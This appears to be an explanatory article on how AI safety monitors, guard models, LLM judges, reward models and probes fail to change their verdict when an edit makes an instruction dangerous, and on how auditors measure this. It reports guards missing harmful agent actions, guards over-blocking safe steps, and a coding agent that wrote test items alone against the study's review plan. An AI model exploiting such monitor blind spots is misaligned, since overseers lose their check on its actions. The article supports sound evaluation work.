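# Excessive invariance in AI monitors, filters and reward models

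## What does it mean for a monitor to be too invariant?

A monitor is excessively invariant when its verdict stays the same after an edit to its input that should have changed the verdict. A monitor is any program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and judges whether they are acceptable. Companies use monitors to block dangerous requests to chatbots and to stop AI agents (language models that can run commands or edit files) from doing damage. Research on the robustness of monitors has mostly dealt with the opposite error, oversensitivity, in which a harmless rewording changes the verdict.

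Suppose a company's only copy of its customer records is a backup, and an employee tells an agent to "delete the backup after copying it to the new server." This is a routine job. If the instruction said "before" instead of "after", an agent that obeyed it would destroy the records, because there would be nothing left to copy. A monitor that reads these instructions should approve the first and stop the second, and it is too invariant if it gives both the same verdict.

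Two inputs like these, which differ only in the detail that decides the right verdict, form a minimal pair, and the edit that turns one into the other is a meaning-changing edit. Replacing "after copying it" with "once you have copied it" is a meaning-preserving edit, so the verdict should stay the same. Developers therefore want some invariance, because a monitor would be useless if its verdict depended on whether the employee wrote "please".

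### The kinds of monitor

A guard model is a separate model that labels text, or an agent's actions, as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to build one. In the older way, developers label thousands of examples under a written policy and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from the examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the content as input, and return a conclusion along with their reasoning. Only this second kind could respond to a change in the policy without retraining. If the company rewrites its rules so that nobody may delete a backup without a manager's approval, the right verdict on the "after" instruction changes, but a classifier of the older kind will keep approving the instruction until someone retrains it.

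An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, usually against written criteria called a rubric. Benchmarks for agent safety rely on such judges. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes how the judge reads a record of an agent's steps together with a written policy and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Judges differ only slightly from guard models, mainly in that guard models are trained specially for the job.

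Unlike guard models, which output a label, reward models output a score. Developers use the score to train another model, by reinforcing high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, so it could in principle give a low score to the exact step where a plan puts the deletion before the copy.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns activations from a middle layer of the model into a score and gives the verdict "harmful" if the score exceeds a threshold τ. It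 needs very little extra compute because the language model computes its activations anyway. This work informed the probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. A second language model that reads the text adds compute and delay with every call, though *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that it can be precise and can check an output before anyone receives it.

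Developers often stack these programs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of its internal system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A later layer can correct an earlier layer's mistake only if the case reaches it. In the two-stage design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the language model examines an input only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. If the probe gave "before" the same low score as "after", the more capable language model would never examine it.

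### Who decides what the right verdict is

Judging a verdict wrong requires a right verdict to compare it with, and the source of the right verdict is usually called the oracle. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, take the oracle to be a human decision-maker or the unknown true function that learning theory assumes. For a monitor, the oracle is in practice careful human judgement or a rule that determines the answer.

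*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which concerns the safety classifiers that gate deployed chatbots, observes that language models have no agreed formal definition of safety, and that in practice "safe" means whatever the deployed classifier lets through. Taken literally, that definition would make excessive invariance impossible, because the monitor would be right about both backup instructions whatever it answered. The paper's remedy is an oracle, either human annotators or an LLM judge, that applies the deployer's written policy. The LLM judge is the weaker choice here. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that if a model decides which edits ought to change a verdict, the experiment tests models against models and will not reveal a weakness that they share. Their study gave that decision to human annotators.

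Chen and colleagues also point out that whether an edit changes the meaning depends on the criterion. A judge that grades politeness should give a text the same grade whether it says "before" or "after", because the two words are equally polite. Nor does the size of an edit determine whether the correct verdict changes, since a two-word edit can reverse the verdict and a rewrite of a whole paragraph can leave it the same.

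### Four cases, two errors

An edit can change the oracle's verdict, the monitor's verdict, both, or neither. Assume that the monitor judged the original correctly.

| Edit | Monitor's verdict stays the same | Monitor's verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving ("after copying it" becomes "once you have copied it") | Correct | Oversensitivity |
| Meaning-changing ("after" becomes "before") | Excessive invariance | Correct, provided the new verdict is the right one |

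The condition in the last cell matters only when the monitor has more than two possible verdicts. For example, a monitor that can allow a case, block it or refer it to a human might change its verdict from "allow" to "refer" when the right verdict was "block".

Tests that use only meaning-preserving edits cannot distinguish a good monitor from one that ignores its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same answer to everything. No rewording can change its verdict, so it is perfectly robust by the usual standard, but it fails on every meaning-changing edit. More generally, let S be the share of meaning-preserving edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and R the share of meaning-changing edits that change it. Chen and colleagues prove that for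 any pair of values between 0 and 1, some judge has exactly that S and that R. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A high S therefore puts no bound on R.

The proof is elementary and concerns only what is possible. Its judge answers partly at random, and nobody would build it. S and R might well rise together in real judges, but the proof shows that this has to be measured, not assumed.

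### The formal definitions

The definitions come from research on image classifiers. Jacobsen and colleagues write D(x) for the classifier's verdict on an input x and o(x) for the oracle's. The pre-image of x is the set of all inputs x* that get the same verdict:

{ x* : D(x*) = D(x) }

Every classifier sorts a vast number of inputs into a few verdicts, so the pre-image of a verdict, the set of inputs that receive it, is always huge. That alone does no harm. Let o(x) be the oracle's verdict on an input x. A change Δx to the input is *semantic* if o(x) ≠ o(x + Δx) and *nuisance* if o(x) = o(x + Δx). A good classifier keeps its verdict under nuisance changes and alters it under semantic ones. If a semantic change leaves the classifier's verdict the same, the changed input is called an invariance-based adversarial example. Researchers have constructed many of these for image-recognition networks.

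The same paper defines stricter pre-images, which are sets of inputs that produce the same output scores or the same activations at some internal layer. Inputs with the same activations at a layer must get the same verdict, but inputs can also get the same verdict with quite different activations. This matters for probes because if "after" and "before" led to the same activations at the layer a probe reads, retraining that probe could not separate the two instructions. If the activations differ but the probe's verdict doesn't, a better probe might separate them.

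Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately narrow the definition. They start from an input x that the classifier f gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), where O is the oracle. An ε-bounded invariance example is then an input x* that meets three conditions:

- f(x*) = f(x): the classifier's verdict is unchanged.
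- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) ≠ ⊥: the right verdict has changed, and x* still has one. The symbol ⊥ stands for inputs that the oracle cannot label, such as a scrawl that is no digit or a scrambled instruction that means nothing.
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the distance between the two inputs is at most ε.

The third condition is the addition, and without it the definition is far too broad. Suppose a monitor correctly approves the "after" instruction and wrongly approves a request to email the payroll file to a stranger. The verdicts are the same and the right verdicts differ, so the payroll request would count as an invariance failure relative to the backup instruction, even though the two are unrelated. Almost any misclassified input would count, because there is nearly always a correctly judged input with the same verdict to compare it with. With the bound in place, an invariance failure means specifically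 that the monitor's verdict did not respond to a particular small change.

Even so, a wrong verdict counts as excessive invariance only in comparison with another input. Suppose the monitor stops "Delete the backup first, then copy it" but wrongly approves "Delete the backup before copying it". The error is oversensitivity when compared with the first sentence, which means the same but was stopped, and excessive invariance when compared with the "after" instruction, which means something different but was also approved. Jacobsen and colleagues noted that when edits can be any size, the same error can be described either way, depending only on which input it is compared with. Tramèr and colleagues explain that limiting the size of edits separates the two kinds of error only if every edit within the limit preserves the right verdict. One-word edits to an instruction don't meet that condition,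 because changing "after" to "before" can change the right verdict.

Text has no obvious counterpart to the distance between two images, so researchers replace ε with a list of permitted edits. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) allows an attacker to swap one word for its antonym. As with images, the attack succeeds if the true label changes but the model's prediction does not. For agents, the permitted edit may be a change to a fact about the surroundings. *SameFact* (2026) builds pairs in which the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are identical but one safety-relevant fact differs, such as whether an authorization record covers the action. The backup case is a similar pair, because the delete command is the same in both versions but only one log shows a finished copy.

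Some versions of the definition, including the one Jacobsen and colleagues used in 2019, also require that an adversary created x*. For monitors it seems better to drop this condition, since an employee who types "before" by mistake produces the same failure as an attacker who types it on purpose.

### Errors in both directions

A monitor that can only approve or stop an instruction is wrong about one of the two backup instructions if it gives both the same verdict. If it approves both, the harmful edit to the safe instruction passes and the records are lost. If it stops both, an employee who wrote "before" by accident will still be blocked after correcting the word. *Regime-Conditional Verification* builds its method on this asymmetry between a classifier's two kinds of error, clearing a violation and flagging a harmless input.

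In the example of the second direction, the filter is too invariant because its verdict stayed the same after someone removed the danger. This is easy to mistake for oversensitivity, because people call an overcautious filter "too sensitive". An oversensitive filter would approve "after copying it" but block "once you have copied it", even though the two phrases mean the same thing.

Which direction does more harm depends on the setting. Both are serious in cybersecurity, where Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests look very much like common and valuable defensive ones. A monitor whose verdict depends only on the topic will therefore either allow attackers' requests or block defenders' requests.

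### When the output is a score

Reward models and probes output numbers, and two different inputs rarely get exactly the same number, so "the verdict stays the same" needs a different definition for them. Suppose a user asks how to move their only backup to a new server. One answer advises deleting the old copy after the transfer, and another, otherwise identical, advises deleting it before. The oracle ranks the second answer lower, so its reward should be lower too. In the simplest version of the failure, r(x*) ≥ r(x), where r is the reward, x is the good answer and x* is the bad one. The failure also occurs in the other direction, when someone repairs a bad answer and its reward doesn't rise.

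Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used this kind of criterion for models that answer questions about a passage. They counted a failure only when the model gave its old answer to a changed question with *higher* probability than before. In their example, a BERT Large model is asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, and it correctly answers "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Fort Caroline" is replaced with "Robert Oppenheimer", the passage no longer contains an answer to the question, but the probability of "San Mateo" rises to 99%.

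That criterion may be too strict for a reward model, because any drop in reward passes, even one from 2.10 to 2.09. A drop that small is enough if a developer uses the model only to pick the better of these two answers. But if the reward trains another model, a difference of 0.01 does little to train that model to favor the answer that keeps the records, particularly when a change of tone moves the reward by more. A tolerance δ, set according to what the reward is for, handles this by defining failure as r(x) − r(x*) < δ. Any choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary, so figures for excessive invariance in reward models depend on a decision that figures for yes-or-no monitors don't require.

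### Neighbouring problems that are something else

Low accuracy is the fault most easily confused with excessive invariance, but neither implies the other. A monitor that answered at random would be wrong half the time, yet its verdicts on "delete after copying" and "delete before copying" would differ in about half of all trials. A 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives an example of a classifier that is accurate but too invariant. It must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is nearly 100% accurate on ordinary test points, because the ten missing coordinates seldom affect the answer. But any point on the inner sphere can be moved to the outer sphere by increasing only those ten coordinates,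 which changes the right answer without changing the classifier's measurement. A monitor can have the same fault. If the right verdict depends on the order of deleting and copying in one request in ten thousand, a monitor that ignores the order can still be right 99.99% of the time.

A badly set threshold can also produce identical verdicts, but this is much easier to fix. Suppose a probe scores "after" at 0.40 and "before" at 0.70, and the threshold is 0.80. Both instructions pass, so by the definition the verdict is excessively invariant. The score did change with the edit, though, so lowering the threshold to 0.60 would separate the pair. If both instructions score 0.40, no threshold can separate them. Lowering the threshold will also flag more harmless inputs.

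Comparing two judges at their default settings can therefore mislead. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have the higher R and still be worse. In their example, one judge is set to R = 0.9, which lowers its S to 0.1, and a second is set to R = 0.1. When the second judge is also set to R = 0.9, its S is above 0.1, and it has the higher S at every other matched R too. It looked worse only because of its default threshold. They therefore compare judges at equal S.

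People disagree about the effect of some edits, and a monitor that gives the same verdict before and after such an edit may not be making an error. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether adding a short explanatory phrase made a scientific claim say more than its evidence allowed. One annotator said yes for 32 of 46 items and the other two almost never did, so that type of edit was dropped from the study. Two annotators checked 120 of the pairs in *SameFact*, and both passed 105 of them on every criterion. That is a good result, but it still leaves one pair in eight open to some objection. The backup pair is also open to objection unless it specifies that the backup is the only copy. If there is a second copy elsewhere, deleting this one before copying it is merely clumsy, and approving both instructions would be defensible.

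### Other names for the same error

Researchers in different fields have given this error different names. Niu and Bansal (2018) call it "over-stability" in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. They sort edits into "Should-Change" and "Should-Not-Change". One Should-Change edit turns "You need to install Ubuntu" into "You need to uninstall Ubuntu", which is similar to swapping "after" for "before". Welbl and colleagues call the error "undersensitivity". Chen, Ji and Evans found the existing vocabulary confusing and proposed "obstinacy" for a model that keeps its answer when it should change it, and "fickleness" for the opposite error.

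The word "invariance" on its own can mislead, because much of the literature uses it for a desirable property. Chen and colleagues use it as the name for S, which should be high, and they call a judge with high S and low R "insensitive". *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* likewise uses "policy invariance" for a set of minimum requirements that every safety judge ought to meet.

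## How can excessive invariance be measured?

An auditor measures excessive invariance by giving a monitor many minimal pairs and counting how often its verdict changes as it should. Most of the effort goes into checking that each edit changed the correct verdict and nothing else, because bad pairs can shift the result as much as a real difference between two monitors would.

### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

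The method grew out of a problem with ordinary test sets. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs, words such as "cat" and "sleeping" almost never appeared in pairs where the first sentence implied the second. A model could use those words as a shortcut and still score well on test items from the same collection.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to break such patterns by rewriting film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A bidirectional LSTM (an older kind of neural network) trained on the original reviews correctly labelled 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. The accuracy of BERT, a newer model at the time, fell less.

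Kaushik and colleagues made their edits mainly to improve training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of edit for testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a small group of inputs close to one test item x, usually with different correct labels from x. A model passes a set only if it labels x and all the other inputs correctly. Its contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. When each set contains only x and one other input, this is the same as pair accuracy.

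One of their edits replaces "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reverses the order of two events, much as the backup example does. On the dataset that sentence came from, CogCompTime2.0 scored 73.2% on original items and 63.3% on edited ones, but it got every member right in only 40.6% of sets. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on originals and 84.2% on edited versions, and it got both right in 77.8% of pairs. These figures imply that BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. Since there are only two labels and the reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, nearly all of its failures were cases of excessive invariance, in which it gave both reviews the same label.

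To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder questions may explain part of the 15-point drop in the model XLNet's score there.

### Choosing the detail and writing the pairs

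To audit a monitor, the auditor starts from the policy it enforces and picks a detail that decides the verdict under that policy, such as whether the copy comes before the deletion. Auditors can find more such details in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), although that benchmark tests agents, not monitors. *AURA-Eval* varies how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or files it touches, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on it, whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it afterwards. It varies a detail only where the scenario already contains something to change, for example by replacing a recoverable delete command with a permanent one.

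A test for excessive invariance needs more than one kind of edit. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that editors who rely on simple patterns change only a few of the features that matter. That paper is about training data, but tests have the same problem. If every pair swaps "after" for "before", a good result shows only that the monitor responds to those two words. Several people writing edits will probably find more kinds than one person would. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same film review to two workers, the positions the workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

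Pairs for agent monitors are harder to write because the input is a whole log of an agent's work. In one log of each AURA-Eval pair, some action would do what the user asked without causing the harm, and in the other, no such action exists. A language model must turn one log into the other with the smallest edit that works, keeping the same tools and number of steps. It may change only what the user wrote or what the environment returned, so the agent's thoughts and actions stay the same, character for character. A monitor that used only the agent's actions therefore could not tell the two logs apart.

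Reviewing models then check each rewrite against eight criteria and reject it if it fails any of them. The most common fault is that the rewriting model makes the situation safe by undoing a deliberate variation already in the scenario, for example by restoring a confirmation step that had been removed. Human audits during development also found rewrites that changed several risk factors at once, and rewrites in which the agent's frozen steps no longer made sense in the edited setting. Incoherent steps would spoil a monitor audit too, since a monitor might flag the log for the incoherence. The final dataset contains 408 pairs.

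Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing edits, because this biases the test towards that model's quirks. For most of their datasets, each edit took one to three minutes to write, so 200 pairs would take between three and ten hours.

### Checking that the right verdict changed

Edits sometimes fail even when the writers know what they are supposed to do. Kaushik and colleagues inspected the rewritten reviews by hand and rejected about 2%. In a second task, workers edited one sentence to change its logical relation to another. Three other workers checked each edit, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

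Language models can do this checking cheaply, but less reliably. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied probes that read concepts such as sentiment from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein needed edits that changed an irrelevant attribute of a text but not the concept. Two LLM judges, one from the Qwen family and the other gpt-oss-120b, compared the original and edited texts without being told which was which or what was supposed to differ, and Klein kept an edit only if both judges accepted it. An invariance audit needs the opposite kind of edit, one that changes the concept and leaves irrelevant attributes alone, but it can use the same procedure.

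The two judges often disagreed. Klein reports κ values from 0.06 to 0.55 depending on the kind of edit, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The Qwen judge was much stricter and often objected to harmless synonym swaps.

Requiring both judges to accept still helped. On restaurant reviews that people had already labelled, the rule rejected 84% of failed edits and raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%. It also rejected half of the good edits. The surviving pairs may be easier than the rest, which would make a monitor look better than it is.

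Klein then planted errors in accepted edits to see which ones the judges would catch. Both judges accepted a reversed opinion in 6% to 8% of product reviews. They both accepted a minor factual change in 52% to 88% of cases across the product reviews and biographies, partly because the acceptance rule allowed minor changes. An auditor of monitors would need a stricter rule, because a fact that is minor in most documents can determine the correct verdict, as "There is another copy on the old server" does in the backup case.

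A rule is better than a judge when it can determine the answer. Klein's judges missed real changes in a pilot on product reviews, so a word list checked those edits instead. For the backup pair, an auditor could run both instructions on a throwaway machine and see whether the records survive.

### Controls

Each pair needs at least two controls. A meaning-preserving edit, such as changing the wording to "once you have copied it", measures oversensitivity. A placebo edit should resemble the meaning-changing edit in size and place but change nothing that matters, for example by replacing "the new server" with "the second server". Without the placebo, an auditor cannot tell whether the monitor responded to the order of events or just to the change of a word. Matching the size is hard. Klein's placebos for the restaurant reviews were synonym swaps, which were much smaller than the human rewrites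 they were controls for.

The monitor should judge each version separately, with the same instructions and threshold, because in deployment it would see only one. Some variants of this design keep the input fixed and change the written policy. Others keep an agent's tool call fixed and change a fact about the agent's environment. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also search for different inputs that produce the same output.

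### Flip rate, pair accuracy and what they hide

Suppose the monitor can only approve or stop, and each pair has a safe member and a dangerous one. The monitor can get both right, approve both, stop both, or get both wrong by stopping the safe one and approving the dangerous one. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes in the right direction, and pair accuracy is the share on which both verdicts are right. The two measures are equal here because the verdict changes in the right direction exactly when both verdicts are right.

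Flip rate and pair accuracy can differ when a monitor has a third possible verdict, such as referring an instruction to a human. If a monitor allows the "after" instruction and refers the "before" instruction, its verdict has changed in the right direction. But if the policy required a block, the second verdict is still wrong, so the pair counts towards the flip rate but not towards pair accuracy.

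Some studies count every change of verdict, in either direction, which can make a bad monitor look better than it is. A monitor that decided by coin toss would score 50% by that count but judge both inputs correctly in only a quarter of pairs. A monitor that flags everything has a flip rate of zero because its verdict never changes, but it would look perfect in a report that gave only its detection rate, since it catches every dangerous input.

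*Euston* (2026) trains a model to spot corrupted mathematical statements. Over 200 matched pairs, it separately measures how often the model's verdicts on the two statements differ and how often those differences are in the right direction. The trained model's verdicts differed on 41% of pairs, and 84.1% of those differences were in the right direction. The base model's verdicts differed on 21% of pairs, and 40.5% of those differences were in the right direction, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Training raised the number of pairs with both verdicts correct from 17 to 69. The 84.1% figure is accurate but easy to misread, because it excludes the 118 pairs on which the trained model gave both statements the same verdict.

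### A worked audit

An invented audit shows how the figures fit together. An auditor writes 200 pairs based on the backup policy and runs a monitor on them:

| Monitor's verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approves the safe member, stops the dangerous one | 130 |
| Approves both | 52 |
| Stops both | 14 |
| Stops the safe member, approves the dangerous one | 4 |

The flip rate is 130/200, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 71%, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions. The monitor was excessively invariant on 66 pairs, or 33%. In 52 of them it missed a danger, and in the other 14 it kept blocking after the danger had gone.

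Ordinary accuracy is much higher, at 81.5% (326 of 400 judgements), because the monitor got one judgement right in each of the 66 pairs where it gave the same answer twice.

Suppose a careful reader finds that 20 of the edits never changed the right verdict, perhaps because the log mentioned a second backup. Those pairs should be left out of the count. If the monitor kept its verdict on all 20, it was right to do so, and the flip rate rises to 130/180, or 72%. If it changed its verdict on all 20, those changes were errors, and the rate falls to 110/180, or 61%. A 10% failure rate among edits is close to what Kaushik and colleagues found in their sentence task, and it can move the result by about as much as sampling error does. Collecting more pairs of the same quality would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for the bad edits.

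The auditor also rewords each safe instruction without changing its meaning, and the monitor changes its verdict on 16 of 200, or 8%. The auditor should report both the 33% excessive invariance and the 8% oversensitivity, because it is easy to improve either figure by making the other worse.

The Wilson interval assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 200 by varying 50 base instructions, four pairs would share each base and tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval would understate the uncertainty. To account for this, Shang and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling whole source scenarios, along with everything derived from them.

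Comparing two monitors also requires a paired test, such as the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs on which exactly one monitor succeeds. Suppose a second monitor has a flip rate of 60% on the same 200 pairs. If it fails on 25 pairs that the first gets right and succeeds on 15 that the first gets wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.15). If it fails on 10 pairs that the first gets right and succeeds on none that the first gets wrong, chance is a poor explanation (p is about 0.002).

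*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) applies the test to two programs that decide whether new information makes a stored fact out of date. At a threshold where they caught 55 and 56 of 72 outdated facts, each also wrongly retired 15 of 97 facts that still needed confirmation. The programs disagreed on 21 items, split 10 to 11, and the test showed no sign of a difference between them (p = 1.00).

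### Repeated calls and a formatting placebo

Many monitors are language models whose answers vary from one call to the next, so a verdict may change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) presents an audit that accounts for this variation. The audit tests, in order, whether a superficial cue predicts a benchmark's labels, whether a guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and whether editing the cue changes those decisions.

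One evaluation used 1,220 recorded agent steps derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The benchmark wraps the planted text in a tag labelled "INFORMATION". At the evaluation's first level, a crude rule flagged a step if the tag appeared and the tool's name began with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete". The rule caught 97.2% of unsafe steps, and its average accuracy over safe and unsafe steps was 89.4%. A guard could therefore do well on this benchmark while using little information about what the agent was doing.

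At the second level, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps that contained the tag and 0.4% of those without it. This 74-point gap does not measure the effect of the tag alone, because steps with the tag also differ from the others in their requests, histories and risks.

The third level isolates that effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 steps before running any guard on the edited versions, taking eight safe and eight unsafe steps from each of four domains. They prepared five versions of each:

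- the original;
- a version with the tag renamed to "UNTRUSTED EXTERNAL CONTENT";
- a version with the tool's name replaced by a meaningless code;
- a version with both changes;
- a placebo that altered only the spacing of the data format.

Haiku judged every version three times, 960 calls in all, in a shuffled order so that any drift in the service over time would affect all versions alike. For each edit, the measure is the average change in the probability of a block:

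Δ = average over steps of [P(block | edited) − P(block | original)]

Renaming the tag lowered Haiku's blocking by 8.33 percentage points, disguising the tool's name raised it by 11.46, and the placebo lowered it by 1.56. After subtracting the placebo effect, the changes were −6.77 and +13.02 points, and both intervals excluded zero. The effect of renaming the tag is real but far smaller than one would expect from the 74-point gap. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking changed by 0.00 and +1.04 points, so not every model shares Haiku's weakness.

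Luna's results also show why repeated calls matter. Single calls on the original and edited inputs gave different verdicts about 6% to 7% of the time, but so did two calls on the same input. An audit with one call per version would have counted this noise as oversensitivity.

These edits were all meant to preserve the correct verdict, so the experiment tests oversensitivity. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the share of verdicts that change under such edits the "flip rate". A low flip rate is good here but bad in an invariance audit. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, but also about half of the safe originals. The experiment doesn't show whether Haiku would have noticed an edit that made a safe step dangerous.

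The auditor can reuse the same design, including the repeats, the shuffled order and the placebo, but replace the renamed tag with an edit that makes a safe step unsafe. A perfect guard would have Δ = +100 points. A guard that blocks everything would have Δ = 0, and so would one that decides by coin toss, because the edit doesn't change either guard's chance of blocking. Δ is therefore a better summary than a raw count of changed verdicts, which would include the coin toss's random changes.

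Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a very small initial test with eight pairs that differed in whether the agent had authorization. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, an open guard model for tool calls, gave the unsafe member of the pair a higher score in five pairs under one input format and in six under another. The scores were equal in the rest. Nobody checked the pairs independently, and with so few of them, a result of five in eight is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 86%.

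### Rank accuracy and score changes

For reward models and probes, the auditor can compare scores directly. Let x be the good answer, x* the edited bad one, and ΔR = r(x) − r(x*) the drop in reward. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs with ΔR > 0. It requires no threshold, which helps when comparing models with different scales. The oracle only has to know which member of a pair is better, not what score each deserves. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this measure to test models that predict video. One clip shows a barrier stopping a solid object, and its twin shows the object passing through. The model passes if it rates the first clip as more physically possible.

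Rank accuracy doesn't measure the size of the drop, so even a negligible drop counts as a success. A model that scores at random gets 50%, so 60% is a poor result even though it is a majority of cases.

The full distribution of ΔR is more informative than rank accuracy or an average. Klein found that shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In restaurant reviews, edits to what the reviewer said about the food typically shifted a probe's score for *service* by 25% of the gap between good and bad service, but some scores rose and others fell, so the typical net shift was 7%. The probes were applied to Qwen2.5-7B, and food and service were uncorrelated in their training data.

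Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, provide the most developed statistical test for paired scores. They audited 26 reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with ten kinds of edit such as typing errors, synonyms and translation. For each item, they calculated the model's confidence that the preferred answer beats the rejected one:

P = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

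Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. M is the confidence before the edit, M′ is the confidence after it, and ΔM = M − M′ is the drop in confidence. The effect size is the mean of ΔM divided by the standard deviation of ΔM.

To test whether the mean could be due to chance, the program flips the sign of each ΔM at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this B times. If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the sign-flipped results would look like the real one. If c of the B repetitions give a result at least as large as the real one, p = (c + 1)/(B + 1). Zang and colleagues declare a model unsuitable only if p is small and the effect size exceeds a tolerable margin. They also adjust for the number of tests, because ten kinds of edit on 26 models would otherwise produce some false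 alarms. Synonyms and translation did the most widespread damage on chat data.

These edits, too, were meant to preserve the right preference, so a large ΔM was bad. An invariance audit would apply the same calculation to ΔR, where a large value is good. But a significant average shows only that the reward model responds to some edits. Suppose that ΔR is 2 on 50 pairs and exactly 0 on 50 others. The mean is 1, the effect size is about 1, and the result is highly significant, even though the model did not respond to half of the edits. The failure rate is better measured as the share of pairs with ΔR below the tolerance δ. Placebo edits offer a sensible way to choose δ. If 95% of them move the reward by less than 0.3, a drop smaller than 0.3 is hard to distinguish from the effect of changing any words at all.

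### The dependence on an oracle

Every figure above depends on someone knowing the right verdict for both members of each pair. This is the method's main weakness, and better statistics cannot fix it.

Testing for excessive invariance requires more knowledge of the correct verdict than testing for oversensitivity. An auditor who changes only the spacing of a text can be confident that the correct verdict stayed the same, even without knowing what it was. To test for excessive invariance, someone has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text and make an edit that crosses it. Gardner and colleagues warn that automating this usually requires a model that can already do the task, and a developer who had such a model might as well use it as the monitor.

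Current LLM judges make many errors. Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human labels on whether an agent's action was safe. The panel's verdict matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases, or 78.6%. If a judge with that accuracy labelled both members of every pair and its errors were independent, a perfect monitor would appear to get only about 62% of pairs right. All five judges agreed in 38 cases, and they matched the human label in 37 of those. An auditor could keep only pairs with unanimous labels, but that would discard more than half of the cases in this sample, presumably the hardest ones.

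Using a model to write the edits can also make the test less reliable. In *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, an AI coding agent wrote 100 minimal edits. The plan called for two authors and a third person to check the edits, but the agent wrote them all alone, knowing the hypothesis, and no human reviewed them. Most of the edits also changed exactly the feature that one gate's instructions named, such as whether a statement described a plan or a completed fact. According to the paper, the test therefore shows only that this gate applies its stated rule to these texts. The test items were finalized before scoring, which prevents an auditor from dropping inconvenient pairs but doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

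Even with a flawless oracle, the method can find faults but can't prove there are none. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having "only negative predictive power", because nobody can label every input near a given one. If a monitor passes all 200 backup pairs, the auditor learns that it responds to the order of copying and deleting in the phrasings tested. It may still fail to respond to a changed date or a missing approval.

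## Do content filters and guard models notice when the text or the rule changes?

Content filters often still flag a hostile text after an edit makes it harmless. Guard models that are given a written policy often return the same verdict after someone deletes or reverses the rule that the text broke. In most of the tests, the error blocks harmless content, though some guards also let forbidden content through. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models.

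### Adding "not" to an insult

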